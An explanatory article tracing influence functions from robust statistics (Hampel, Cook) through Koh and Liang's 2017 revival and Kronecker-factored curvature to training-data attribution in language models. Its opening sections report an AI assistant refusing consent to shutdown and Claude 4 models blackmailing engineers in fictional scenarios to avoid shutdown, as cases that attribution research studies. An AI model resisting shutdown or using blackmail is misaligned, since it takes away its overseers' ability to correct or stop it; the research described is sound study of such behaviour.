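# Influence functions and Kronecker-factored curvature: from robust statistics and optimization to tracing what language models learned

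## The question: which training examples shaped a model's answer?

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the late 1960s and 1970s to find out how far one bad measurement could throw off an average or a regression line. Machine-learning researchers have applied it to neural networks since 2017 and to large language models since 2023. For language models, the examples are passages of text, and researchers use influence functions to explain something the model wrote. At the scale of these models, the calculation depends on Kronecker-factored curvature, a family of approximations that researchers originally developed to make neural networks train faster.

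In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examine a case in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over, that the experimenters now need to shut the assistant down, and that they would like its consent. The assistant answers that it would prefer to continue existing and learning, and adds, "I do not consent to being shut down." The model that gave this answer learned to write from many millions of passages of text. Influence functions are meant to identify which of those passages made the answer likely.

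The answer alone cannot settle the matter, because several quite different histories could have produced it. The model might be stitching together sentences that it has nearly memorized. It might be imitating a kind of character, the reluctant machine of fiction, without copying any one text. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language account from the AI company that ran the study, explains how the training texts could tell these apart. If the model splices, the most influential passages should contain nearly the same thoughts as the answer. If they share only a theme with it, the model has probably picked up something more abstract. (The assistant had gone through further training on conversations, while the study examined only the first stage, pretraining, and in smaller models. So the study concerns how such an answer entered the model's repertoire, and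 leaves open why the assistant chose it.)

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. They think the models most likely learned how AIs behave from science fiction. To test this, they trained models on newly written stories about well-behaved AIs, and the misbehaviour became less frequent. This is good evidence that fiction can shift the behaviour, but it does not identify which texts in the original training data produced it. Finding those texts is a job for training data attribution, the general name for methods that score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour.

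### What training does

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest model in the 2023 study has about 52 billion of them. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters hold everything it has retained from its training text.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, summed over a passage. A token given a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token given a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the training set small.

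The search relies on the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is a slope that measures how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves every parameter a little way down its slope. It usually estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples, because using the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation.

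Each training example has a gradient, and the gradient for the whole training set is the average of these. At a minimum of the loss, the average is zero, but most of the individual gradients are not. They cancel because different examples push the parameters in different directions. If one of these examples is removed, the rest no longer cancel, so the parameters settle somewhere slightly different.

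How far away the parameters settle depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as they move. With a single parameter, curvature is one number, large at the bottom of a narrow valley and small at the bottom of a broad one. The same push moves the resting point further in the broad valley because the opposing slope builds up more slowly. Grosse's 2021 lecture notes, *Taylor Approximations*, illustrate this with a curve that has one sharp minimum and one flat one. Tilting the curve shifts the flat minimum more.

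With many parameters, the loss may be steeply curved in one direction and almost flat in another. The Hessian matrix describes the curvature in every direction. It has one row and one column per parameter, and its entries are the second derivatives of the loss.

### Removing one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's predictions would change if a particular training example had not been there. Grosse and colleagues ask what would happen if the training set contained an extra copy of that example. For small changes, the two answers are equal in size and opposite in sign.

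The direct way to measure a training example's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again, and comparing the two models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats the effect of removing an example as the gold-standard definition of influence. Several attribution methods retrain the model, some on many different subsets of the data. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an example's contribution over all the subsets it could be added to, which takes even more computation.

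Even the simplest version, retraining once for each example, is impractical for a large language model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open language models, states that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter model. The run used a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, which at two dollars per processor-hour comes to $2.75 million. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least ten million passages in most of their experiments. Retraining once for each of ten million passages, at the Olmo price, would cost about $27 trillion and occupy the cluster for a million and a half years. At 512 tokens each, those passages would contain about 5 billion tokens, a small sample compared with the 5.5 trillion used in the first phase of Olmo 3's pretraining.

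Leave-one-out retraining also underestimates the influence of repeated text, and a larger budget would not fix this. If a corpus contains forty near-copies of a story, deleting one leaves thirty-nine, so the measured effect will be close to zero however much the story shaped the model's answer.

Influence functions consider a tiny change in an example's weight instead of deleting the example. Every example normally has the same weight in the average loss. The influence function is the rate at which the best parameters, or some quantity computed from them, change as one example's weight changes. One can calculate this rate from the existing model without retraining. Multiplying it by the full weight of an example gives an estimate of what leave-one-out retraining would have found. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes the method as tracing the effect of an "infinitesimal downweighting" on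 the model's behaviour.

### The expression and its three factors

In words, the estimate is a product:

*the query's gradient × the inverse of the curvature × the training example's gradient*

The query is the text whose origin we want to trace, here the request for consent and the assistant's refusal. The full formula adds only a minus sign, because training moves parameters down the slope of the loss. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

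A training example's gradient describes how training on that example changes each parameter. The gradient is small for a passage that the model already predicts almost perfectly and can be large for one that it predicts poorly.

The inverse curvature converts that push into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Even a strong push moves the parameters only a little in a direction that would raise the loss on a great deal of other text, while a weak push moves them far in a direction that barely affects that loss.

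The query's gradient, which measures how the log-probability of the refusal depends on each parameter, converts the shift in parameters into a single score. The score is positive if giving the example more weight would make the refusal more likely, and negative if it would make it less likely. An example can shift the parameters considerably and still score zero if the shift doesn't affect this particular answer.

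The middle factor accounts for the loss being more curved in some directions than in others. Leaving it out and checking only whether the two gradients point the same way takes much less computation, and a training step on a passage does help the query if both gradients favor moving the parameters in the same direction. But this shortcut assumes that the loss is equally curved in every direction, which can lead it to rank passages wrongly. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Increasing either parameter raises the probability of the answer equally. Passage A pushes the first parameter with strength 3, and passage B pushes the second with strength 1. Comparing gradients alone makes A look three times as important as B, but dividing each push by the curvature along its parameter gives A a score of 0.03 and B a score of 1.

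Koh and Liang found a real example of this in a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. No pixel in these images has a negative value, so any two images overlap to some degree. Without the curvature term, every training image of a 7 was therefore rated helpful for recognizing a given test 7, and every image of a 1 was rated harmful. With the term restored, many of the 7s were rated harmful because they were drawn so differently from the test image that they made the model less confident that it was a 7.

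In a real network, unlike the invented one, the steep and shallow directions do not line up with individual parameters. Moving one parameter changes the slope on others, which then have to readjust, so the calculation requires the inverse of the entire matrix rather than division entry by entry. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. With 52 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and no computer could store a matrix that large, let alone invert it.

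The expression also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence* points out that the loss of a neural network often has flat or downward-curving directions, and that developers rarely train one all the way to a minimum. This raises a serious question about what the number measures, which a faster calculation does not answer.

### Where statistics and optimization meet

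The inverse curvature is also where two lines of research with different aims met. The expression comes from statistics. Hampel (1974) studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator, to judge how robust the estimator is to small departures from the assumed model. Koh and Liang took the version with the inverse Hessian from later work by Cook and Weisberg.

Researchers in optimization, the study of how to find a minimum efficiently, had also been struggling with the same curvature matrix. Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss is steep in some directions and nearly level in others. Second-order methods correct for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix before each update, so that the parameters take larger steps in level directions and smaller ones in steep directions. An influence calculation requires the same operation, known as an inverse-Hessian-vector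 product. While an optimizer uses the result to update the parameters, an influence calculation applies the inverse curvature once, to the query's gradient, and then compares the result with the gradient of each training passage.

Koh and Liang's solver, which they borrowed from optimization, approximates the product step by step without writing the matrix down. But it can need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) provided a method that needs less computation. This method, K-FAC, approximates the curvature of each layer of a network using two much smaller matrices that can be inverted separately. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018)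 made the approximation more accurate with a variant called EK-FAC. Both methods were meant to speed up training. They suit influence calculations because most of the computation goes into fitting the approximation, which happens once per model, and each further query then takes little computation.

Hampel published his paper on the influence curve in 1974. Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015, and Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning in 2017. George and colleagues introduced EK-FAC in 2018, and in 2023 Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence functions for language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

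## Influence functions in robust statistics, 1968 to 1986

A few wrong or unusual measurements can greatly change the result of a standard statistical calculation. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, illustrates this with the temperature and brightness of 47 stars in a cluster, of which 43 are main-sequence stars and four are giants. An ellipse based on the average and spread of all 47 describes the cluster badly, because the giants shift its centre and distort its shape. Without them, the same calculation gives an ellipse that fits the main group well.

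Outliers are not always as easy to find and set aside as the giants, which stand out in a plot of the stars. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, points out that outliers can be hard to recognize without an estimate that they have not already distorted, and that several outliers can mask one another. Contamination too slight to notice can also matter. In the early twentieth century, Ronald Fisher preferred to estimate the spread of normally distributed data with the standard deviation, while Arthur Eddington preferred a version of the average absolute deviation. Fisher's estimator is about 12% more efficient if every observation comes from the same normal distribution, but Nagy calculates that this advantage disappears if about two observations in a thousand come from a distribution three times as wide.

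Robust statistics is the study of methods that still work when the data depart a little from the assumed model. Starting with his 1968 doctoral thesis, Frank Hampel developed a way to calculate how far an observation at any given value would move an estimate.

### The derivative of an estimator

An estimator is a rule for computing a number from data, such as the mean or the median. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator T as a function whose input is a distribution F. A sample of n observations is treated as a distribution that puts weight 1/n on each observation. Because these weights can vary continuously, it makes sense to take the derivative of T with respect to them.

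To do so, multiply every weight in F by 1 − ε and put the remaining weight, ε, on a single point x. If ε is 0.01, one observation in a hundred now sits at x and the rest still follow F. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves as ε increases from zero:

*IF(x) = the limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε*

Here δₓ stands for the distribution that has all its weight at x. Hampel's name for this function was the influence curve.

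If F has mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx, which differs from μ by ε(x − μ). Dividing by ε gives the influence of x on the mean, which is x − μ. This grows without limit as x moves away from μ, so a single observation can shift the mean by any amount.

For the median, suppose x lies above the original median m. Half of the mixture's weight must lie below the new median, and all of that half comes from F, whose weights have been multiplied by 1 − ε. The share of F below the new median is therefore 1/(2(1 − ε)), or roughly 1/2 + ε/2. To cover the extra ε/2, the median must move up by ε/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density of F at m. Dividing by ε gives an influence of 1/(2f(m)). If x lies below m, the influence is −1/(2f(m)), and in both cases it doesn't depend on how far x is from m.

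For a standard normal distribution, the density at the median, f(m), is about 0.40, so the median's influence function is about 1.25 for points above the median and −1.25 for points below it. If 1% of the data is at 1,000, the mean moves by 10 and the median by about 0.013.

Gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function. It is infinite for the mean and 1/(2f(m)) for the median. Loh presents a theorem that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions with one peak, the median has the lowest gross-error sensitivity of any estimator in a large family. But with clean normal data, the median needs about 1.6 times as many observations as the mean to be equally precise. Nagy finds that the median becomes more precise than the mean once about 10% of the data come from a normal distribution three times as wide, or 2.6% from one five times as wide.

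Each observation pulls the mean towards itself in proportion to its distance. In 1964, Peter Huber proposed a compromise estimator in which the pull grows in the same way up to a chosen distance, then stops growing. Hampel showed that, for normal data, this is the most precise estimator possible for a given limit on gross-error sensitivity.

A derivative describes the effect of very small amounts of contamination. For larger amounts, Hampel used the breakdown point, the largest share of the observations that could take arbitrary values without moving the estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and close to one half for the median. Hampel, Elvezio Ronchetti, Peter Rousseeuw and Werner Stahel brought the theory together in a 1986 textbook. On a page that Loh reprints, they give a rule of thumb that, for simple estimators of a distribution's centre, extrapolating from the influence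 function is quite accurate for contamination up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, these limits are about an eighth and a quarter of the data.

### The formula for a fitted model

The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimizes the sum of absolute distances. Many other estimators also minimize a loss, including regression coefficients and neural network parameters. The same derivation applies to any of them whose loss is smooth.

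Let R(θ) be the average loss over n examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize it, so the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new parameters θ(ε) minimize R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z alone. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too:

*∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0*

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, and then set ε to zero. By the chain rule, the first term becomes H × dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian of R at θ̂. The second term leaves ∇L(z, θ̂), because everything else in its derivative has a factor of ε. Solving for dθ/dε gives

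*dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)*

This is the influence estimate without its first factor, the query's gradient. Koh and Liang credit it to a 1982 book by the statisticians Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg. The derivation requires a loss that has second derivatives and curves upward at the minimum. The absolute distance has a kink, so the median needed a separate argument. Hampel's definition also shrinks the weight on the other examples as ε grows, but this does not change the derivative because their average gradient is zero at θ̂.

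For the mean, the loss is half the squared distance, the gradient at an observation x is μ − x, and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives x − μ, as before.

### A worked example with five numbers

The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. Deleting the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, a change of −1.5.

The influence function at 10 is 10 − 4 = 6. Each number has a weight of 1/5 in the average loss, and deleting the 10 removes that weight, so the first-order estimate of the change is −6/5, or −1.2. This estimate has the right sign but is a fifth smaller in magnitude than the actual change.

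The error arises because the Hessian includes the curvature from all five numbers, although only four remain after the deletion. With squared error, each number contributes the same curvature, so the correct calculation divides 6 by 4 instead of 5. Statisticians call the deleted number's share of the curvature its leverage, which here is 1/5, or 0.2. Dividing the first-order estimate by one minus the leverage gives −1.2/0.8 = −1.5, exactly the change found by deletion. The correction is exact because the curvature of a squared-error loss does not depend on the estimate.

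One can also reduce the weight on the 10 gradually. If the other numbers keep a weight of 1 and the 10 has weight w, the mean is (10 + 10w)/(4 + w). Its slope is 1.2 at full weight and rises to 1.875 as w falls to zero. The tangent line at full weight therefore approximates the effect of small reductions well but underestimates the effect of deleting the 10. At half weight, the line gives a mean of 3.40, while the true mean is 3.33.

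If the 10 becomes 1,000, the mean rises to 202 but the median stays at 3. Three of the five values would have to be bad to move the median arbitrarily far. Huber's estimator, which caps each value's pull at a distance of 3, gives 3.25 whether the last number is 10 or 1,000.

Leverage has a similar meaning in linear regression, which predicts an outcome from several explanatory variables. Let X be the table of explanatory variables, with one row per case, and let x be one case's row written as a column. The leverage of that case is v = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. It depends on how unusual the case's explanatory variables are, not on its outcome. Dividing the first-order estimate by 1 − v again gives the exact effect of deleting the case. The leverages in a dataset add up to the number of parameters, so a typical case has high leverage when there are many parameters relative to the number of cases.

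### Error bars and suspicious cases

Statisticians used these derivatives early on to calculate margins of error. The jackknife, an older method, leaves out each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate, and estimates its uncertainty from how much the results vary. In 1972, Louis Jaeckel of Bell Labs described an "infinitesimal jackknife" in an unpublished memorandum. It changes each observation's weight infinitesimally instead of leaving the observation out, which is equivalent to evaluating the influence function on the sample itself. The sum of the squared influences, divided by n², estimates the variance of the estimator.

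For the five numbers, the influences on the mean are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6. Their squares sum to 50, so the infinitesimal jackknife gives a variance of 50/25 = 2. The ordinary jackknife gives 2.5, the same as the textbook formula. The first estimate is again 0.8 times the second, but the gap would be negligible in a large sample.

Cook instead wanted to find the cases in a regression that an analyst should check. Analysts usually looked for large residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted outcomes. A case with high leverage can escape this check because it pulls the fitted line towards itself, which makes its residual small. Analysts could also look at the variance of each residual, which reveals leverage, but then they had two numbers to weigh for every case. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) illustrates this difficulty with four invented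 cases and asks which is most likely to be critical. The table gives their studentized residuals (each residual divided by its standard error) and the leverages calculated from his figures.

| Studentized residual, t | Leverage, v | v / (1 − v) | t² × v / (1 − v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.90 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.732 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |
| 3.000 | 0.50 | 1 | 9 |
| 5.196 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 9 |

All four have the same overall effect on the fit, though for different reasons. The last two could be outliers in the outcome, while the first two have unremarkable outcomes and unusual explanatory variables. The final column, divided by the number of parameters p, is the measure that statisticians now call Cook's distance:

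*D = (t² / p) × v / (1 − v)*

Cook's distance, D, is the distance between the regression coefficients with and without a case, measured on the scale of their confidence region. This region surrounds the fitted coefficients and plausibly contains the true ones. Cook used the exact correction for leverage to show that a single regression on the full data is enough to compute D for every case. If D equals the value at the edge of the 50% confidence region, deleting the case would move the coefficients to that edge, which he thought might be a cause for concern. In an uncomplicated analysis, he wanted the coefficients to stay well inside a region of about 10% whichever case was deleted.

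In the five-number example, the 10 has a Cook's distance of 0.9, and deleting it moves the mean to the edge of a 60% confidence region. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 raises the mean to 202 but the distance only to 1.0, because the bad value also inflates the estimated scatter of the data, which widens the confidence region. Cook's distance is therefore a poor guide to how far the estimate has moved in its original units.

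Cook tried the measure on a well-known dataset that relates total employment in the United States to six economic variables for the 16 years from 1947 to 1962. The most influential year was 1951, which Cook noted was the first full year of the Korean War. Removing it would move the coefficients to the edge of a 35% confidence region. That year had neither the highest leverage nor the largest studentized residual, which belonged to 1956. In his other example, with 13 observations and four explanatory variables, removing the most influential case would move the coefficients only to the edge of a 10% region.

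In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1980) extended the approach to groups of cases. They warned that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the overall relationships between the variables. An analyst who knew which cases these were could decide whether they were useful for the problem at hand. Their example came from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida and had 24 cases and 10 parameters, according to Koh and Liang.

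At that scale, an analyst can look up every suspicious case. The first-order estimate, which assumes an infinitesimal change, also falls well short of the actual effect of deleting a case. With 10 parameters and 24 cases, the average leverage is 10/24, or about 0.42, and deleting a case with that leverage has about 1.7 times the estimated effect. Statisticians working on regression had good reason to use the exact formula, which took hardly any more work.

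### Cook's doubts about the influence curve

By the mid-1980s, deleting cases had become a popular way to test how sensitive an analysis was. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, argued that deletion was too narrow a test. Deletion treats each case as either fully reliable or worthless, which makes sense if the analyst is worried about gross errors such as misrecorded values. But the analyst might instead worry that some cases are a little noisier than the model assumes. In Cook's example, the model assumes equal variance for every case, but the true variances could range from half to twice the assumed value. He noted that variation of this size often goes undetected.

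To study such cases, Cook let the weight on a case take any value, as when the 10 above was gradually reduced. He compared two cases, A and B, with the same Cook's distance, which makes them look equally influential under deletion. His figures correspond to leverages of 0.95 for A and 0.01 for B. Halving the weight on B moves the fitted values about half as far as deleting it would, while halving the weight on A moves them only about 5% as far. Almost all of A's effect appears as its weight approaches zero. The influence function measures the slope at full weight, so it would rank B far above A. Whether that ranking is useful depends on whether the analyst suspects a gross error or only some extra noise.

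Cook and Weisberg had tried to base case diagnostics on Hampel's influence curve in their 1982 book. But in 1986, despite his interest in small changes of weight, Cook wrote that the curve, though it had been valuable for designing robust estimators, "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics. To use it, an analyst had to construct the curve for an underlying distribution, choose among several versions for an actual sample, and then choose how to reduce a list of parameter changes to a single number. Cook thought these steps obscured the problem even in ordinary linear regression, and that more complicated models would make them harder still.

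His alternative starts from the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under a given set of parameters. If ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood and θ̂(ω) are the best parameters when a case has weight ω, the likelihood displacement is

*LD(ω) = 2[ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ̂(ω))]*

This displacement measures how much worse the reweighted parameters fit the original data, so the analyst no longer has to choose how to combine the parameter changes. Cook measured its curvature because the displacement and its slope are both zero at full weight, where θ̂ is already the best fit. B's curvature is about 390 times A's, which easily distinguishes two cases that deletion cannot. An analyst can also change many weights at once and look for the combination that gives the largest curvature, and so find groups of influential cases that deleting one case at a time would miss.

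Despite Cook's objection to the influence curve, his measure contains the same inverse Hessian. Substituting the shift in parameters from the earlier formula into the likelihood displacement gives a curvature of

*2 × gᵀH⁻¹g*

where g is the gradient for the case and H is the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood. The case's gradient also takes the place of the query's gradient, because Cook was measuring the case's effect on the fit as a whole.

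## The 2017 revival: tracing a network's predictions to its training data

Inverting the curvature matrix was easy for datasets as small as Cook and Weisberg's. By 2017, image classifiers were trained on many thousands of examples and often had millions of parameters. Machine-learning researchers had made little use of influence functions. Koh and Liang worked out how to evaluate the old formula on much larger problems, and used it to find the training examples that influenced a single prediction. Their paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

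### From one training example to one test loss

Koh and Liang measured the effect of a training example z on the loss at one test example, the query q. Multiplying the parameter shift from the classical formula by the query's gradient gives

*influence of z on the loss at q = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

A positive value means extra weight on z raises the loss at q, so z harms this prediction, while a negative value means z helps it. As before, the estimated effect of deleting z from n examples is the influence multiplied by −1/n. With 55,000 examples, an influence of −110 means deleting z would raise the loss at q by about 0.002.

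The product can start from either end. Starting from the right, one applies H⁻¹ to the gradient of each training example and then compares the result with the query's gradient. That takes one inverse-Hessian-vector product per training example. Starting from the left, one applies H⁻¹ to the query's gradient once and saves the result,

*s = H⁻¹∇L(q)*

which has one entry per parameter. The influence of any training example is then −s · ∇L(z), an ordinary gradient followed by a sum of products. Both orders give the same answer because H is symmetric, but for one query and 55,000 training examples the second needs one inverse product instead of 55,000. Retraining offers no such choice, since each run reveals the effect of only one change to the data. Grosse and colleagues count this as one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

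The remaining difficulty is finding s. Forming the Hessian and inverting it takes roughly np² + p³ operations for p parameters. Koh and Liang avoided both steps with three tools that other researchers had developed for numerical computing and optimization.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without writing it down

A Hessian-vector product is the Hessian multiplied by a vector v, which has one number per parameter. It measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it. For example, the loss a²b + b² has gradient (4, 5) at a = 1 and b = 2. Increasing both parameters by 0.01 changes the gradient to (4.0602, 5.0401). Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives (6.02, 4.01), close to the exact product of the Hessian and (1, 1), which is (6, 4).

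A smaller step reduces this error, but if the step is too small, the computer has to subtract two almost identical numbers and loses precision. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, removed the problem by differentiating the gradient calculation, line by line, in the direction v. This method gives an exact result, takes about as much computation as a gradient, and stores only a few lists of length p instead of the whole matrix. Paul Werbos and Martin Møller independently found the same procedure. Standard machine-learning software can now do this automatically, and a tutorial on ICLR Blogposts describes the computation required as of the same order as a gradient's.

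Pearlmutter also pointed out how to get from multiplication by H to multiplication by its inverse. Suppose H curves upward in every direction, and consider the function

*½tᵀHt − vᵀt*

Its gradient is Ht − v, which is zero exactly where t = H⁻¹v. Minimizing the function therefore gives the inverse product, and each downhill step requires only products with H.

The conjugate gradient method is an efficient way to minimize a quadratic function of p variables. It chooses each new direction so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it reaches the minimum in at most p iterations, and it usually comes close much sooner. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, used this method to train deep networks that plain gradient descent was training very slowly. Each parameter update required a run of conjugate gradients, which could take hundreds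 of Hessian-vector products even though he stopped it well before it converged. Specialists in optimization had used similar methods for decades.

Conjugate gradients work badly if the matrix changes during a run, because a step in one direction can then undo progress made in earlier ones. Martens therefore kept the same batch of data throughout each run. Koh and Liang used the full training set, so every iteration went through all n examples.

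### A recursion that samples the data

Their faster method came from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*. The algorithm, LiSSA, was an optimizer meant to use curvature while costing no more per step than gradient descent. It relies on a series for the inverse of a number h between 0 and 1:

*1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …*

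For h = 0.5, the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. The same series works for a matrix whose curvature values all lie between 0 and 1, and one can always scale the loss down until none exceeds 1. Written as a recursion that starts from r₀ = v, it becomes

*rⱼ = v + (I − H)rⱼ₋₁*

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Each step uses one Hessian-vector product, and r approaches H⁻¹v.

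LiSSA reduces computation by replacing H at each step with the Hessian of the loss on a single, randomly chosen training example. This estimate is right on average but noisy, so Koh and Liang ran the recursion several times and averaged the results. Agarwal and colleagues had considered only a family of models, including logistic regression, in which the Hessian of one example has a very simple form. Pearlmutter's procedure allowed Koh and Liang to apply the recursion to neural networks.

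The table compares rough operation counts, leaving out constant factors, for 55,000 training examples. The middle column is for a model that Koh and Liang tested, and the last is for an imagined network with a million parameters. The LiSSA row is based on ten runs of 5,000 steps, the setting Koh and Liang used for the smaller model.

| Calculation | 7,840 parameters | 1,000,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
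| Forming and inverting the Hessian | 3.9 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| One iteration of conjugate gradients | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| All 50,000 steps of LiSSA | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 5.0 × 10¹⁰ |

The whole LiSSA estimate thus took slightly less work than a single iteration of conjugate gradients on the full data.

LiSSA is slow, however, in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If h = 0.01, the recursion approaches 100, but it reaches only 64 after 100 steps and needs almost 500 to pass 99. If h = 0.001, it takes about 4,600 steps to come within 1% of the answer. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that LiSSA's updates are identical to those of stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic function, so every new query requires something like a short training run.

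### What loss and curvature add to similarity

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to look for the training examples that most resemble the query. Koh and Liang used logistic regression to show how influence differs from resemblance. This model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability with a function σ that rises from 0 to 1. If the two possible labels y are +1 and −1, the influence of a training example with features x on a query with features x_q is

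*−y_q y × σ(−y_q θᵀx_q) × σ(−y θᵀx) × x_qᵀH⁻¹x*

The two labels determine whether a similar example helps or harms. The factors with σ are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label, for the query and for the training example. A similarity search would leave out the labels and these factors and use only the product of x_q and x. If the model gives one training example's label a probability of 99% and another's 10%, their factors are 0.01 and 0.90, so the second example has ninety times the influence of the first, other things being equal. When Koh and Liang left out the training example's factor, many examples with almost no real influence appeared important.

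The last factor is a similarity corrected for curvature. It closely resembles the leverage that Cook used in linear regression, except that it compares two different examples. In logistic regression, an example adds to the Hessian in proportion to the probability of its label times the probability of the other label. This product is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Most of the curvature therefore comes from examples near the boundary between the classes.

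### Predicted and actual changes

Koh and Liang first tested the estimates on a logistic regression that sorts handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into ten classes. With 784 pixels per image and ten classes, the model has 7,840 parameters. They chose a test image that the model got wrong, computed the influence of all 55,000 training images on its loss, and took the 500 with the largest values, positive or negative. They then deleted these images one at a time, retraining without each one and measuring the change in the test loss. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, whether they computed the inverse product with conjugate gradients or with LiSSA. Even a single LiSSA run, without averaging, was enough to identify the most influential images.

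This is the easiest case, since the loss of a regularized logistic regression has one minimum and curves upward everywhere. For a harder case, they trained a small convolutional network, a type of neural network used for images, on a tenth of the data for 500,000 steps. Training had not converged, and the Hessian had directions of negative curvature. The quadratic approximation has no minimum in those directions, and inverting the Hessian gives a shift with the wrong sign.

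Koh and Liang dealt with this through damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. They set λ to 0.01, so a curvature of −0.003 would become 0.007. Damping also limits movement along directions that are almost flat. A push along a direction with curvature 0.0001 would shift the parameters by 10,000 times its strength without damping, but by only about 99 times with it. Martens had used damping because conjugate gradients would otherwise move too far along flat directions for the quadratic approximation to be reliable. He adjusted λ during training according to how well the approximation had predicted the last improvement. An influence calculation has no such running check, so the estimate depends on the λ chosen.

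Unfinished training raises another difficulty, because the average gradient g is not zero and the parameters would keep moving even if the data stayed the same. Koh and Liang considered a single Newton step, a jump to the minimum of the quadratic approximation, after giving z a small extra weight ε. The step is approximately

*−H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇L(z)*

The first term is the same for every training example, and the second is ε times the usual influence on the parameters. Influence can therefore still distinguish examples if the parameters are near a minimum.

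For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the network's test loss was 0.86. This result is encouraging but narrow. The network had only 2,616 parameters, a third as many as the logistic regression, because repeated retraining was slow. After each deletion, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of restarting from random ones, which favours influence functions because they assume the parameters change only slightly. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, also note that Koh and Liang tested only the most influential individual examples. Other researchers later found much poorer agreement in larger networks.

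Koh and Liang also tested a model whose loss has a kink, like the absolute distance used for the median. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s measures how clearly the model puts an example on the correct side. The loss is a straight line on either side of s = 1, so its second derivative is zero there, however close an example is to the point where it stops contributing to the loss. As a result, influence estimates for a support vector machine separating 1s from 7s were much too large.

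They then replaced the hinge, only for the influence calculation, with a smooth curve:

*t × log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))*

The smooth approximation comes closer to the hinge as t shrinks. With the same trained weights, the predicted effects had a correlation with the results of retraining of 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1. Many neural networks contain similar kinks, and this result suggests that they can be smoothed for the calculation without training a different model.

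### Finding the source of a mistake

The other experiments tested whether the rankings were useful. In one, a logistic regression predicted whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days, using 127 features of 20,000 patients from more than 100 American hospitals. Three of the 24 children under ten in the data had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the four left had been, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set.

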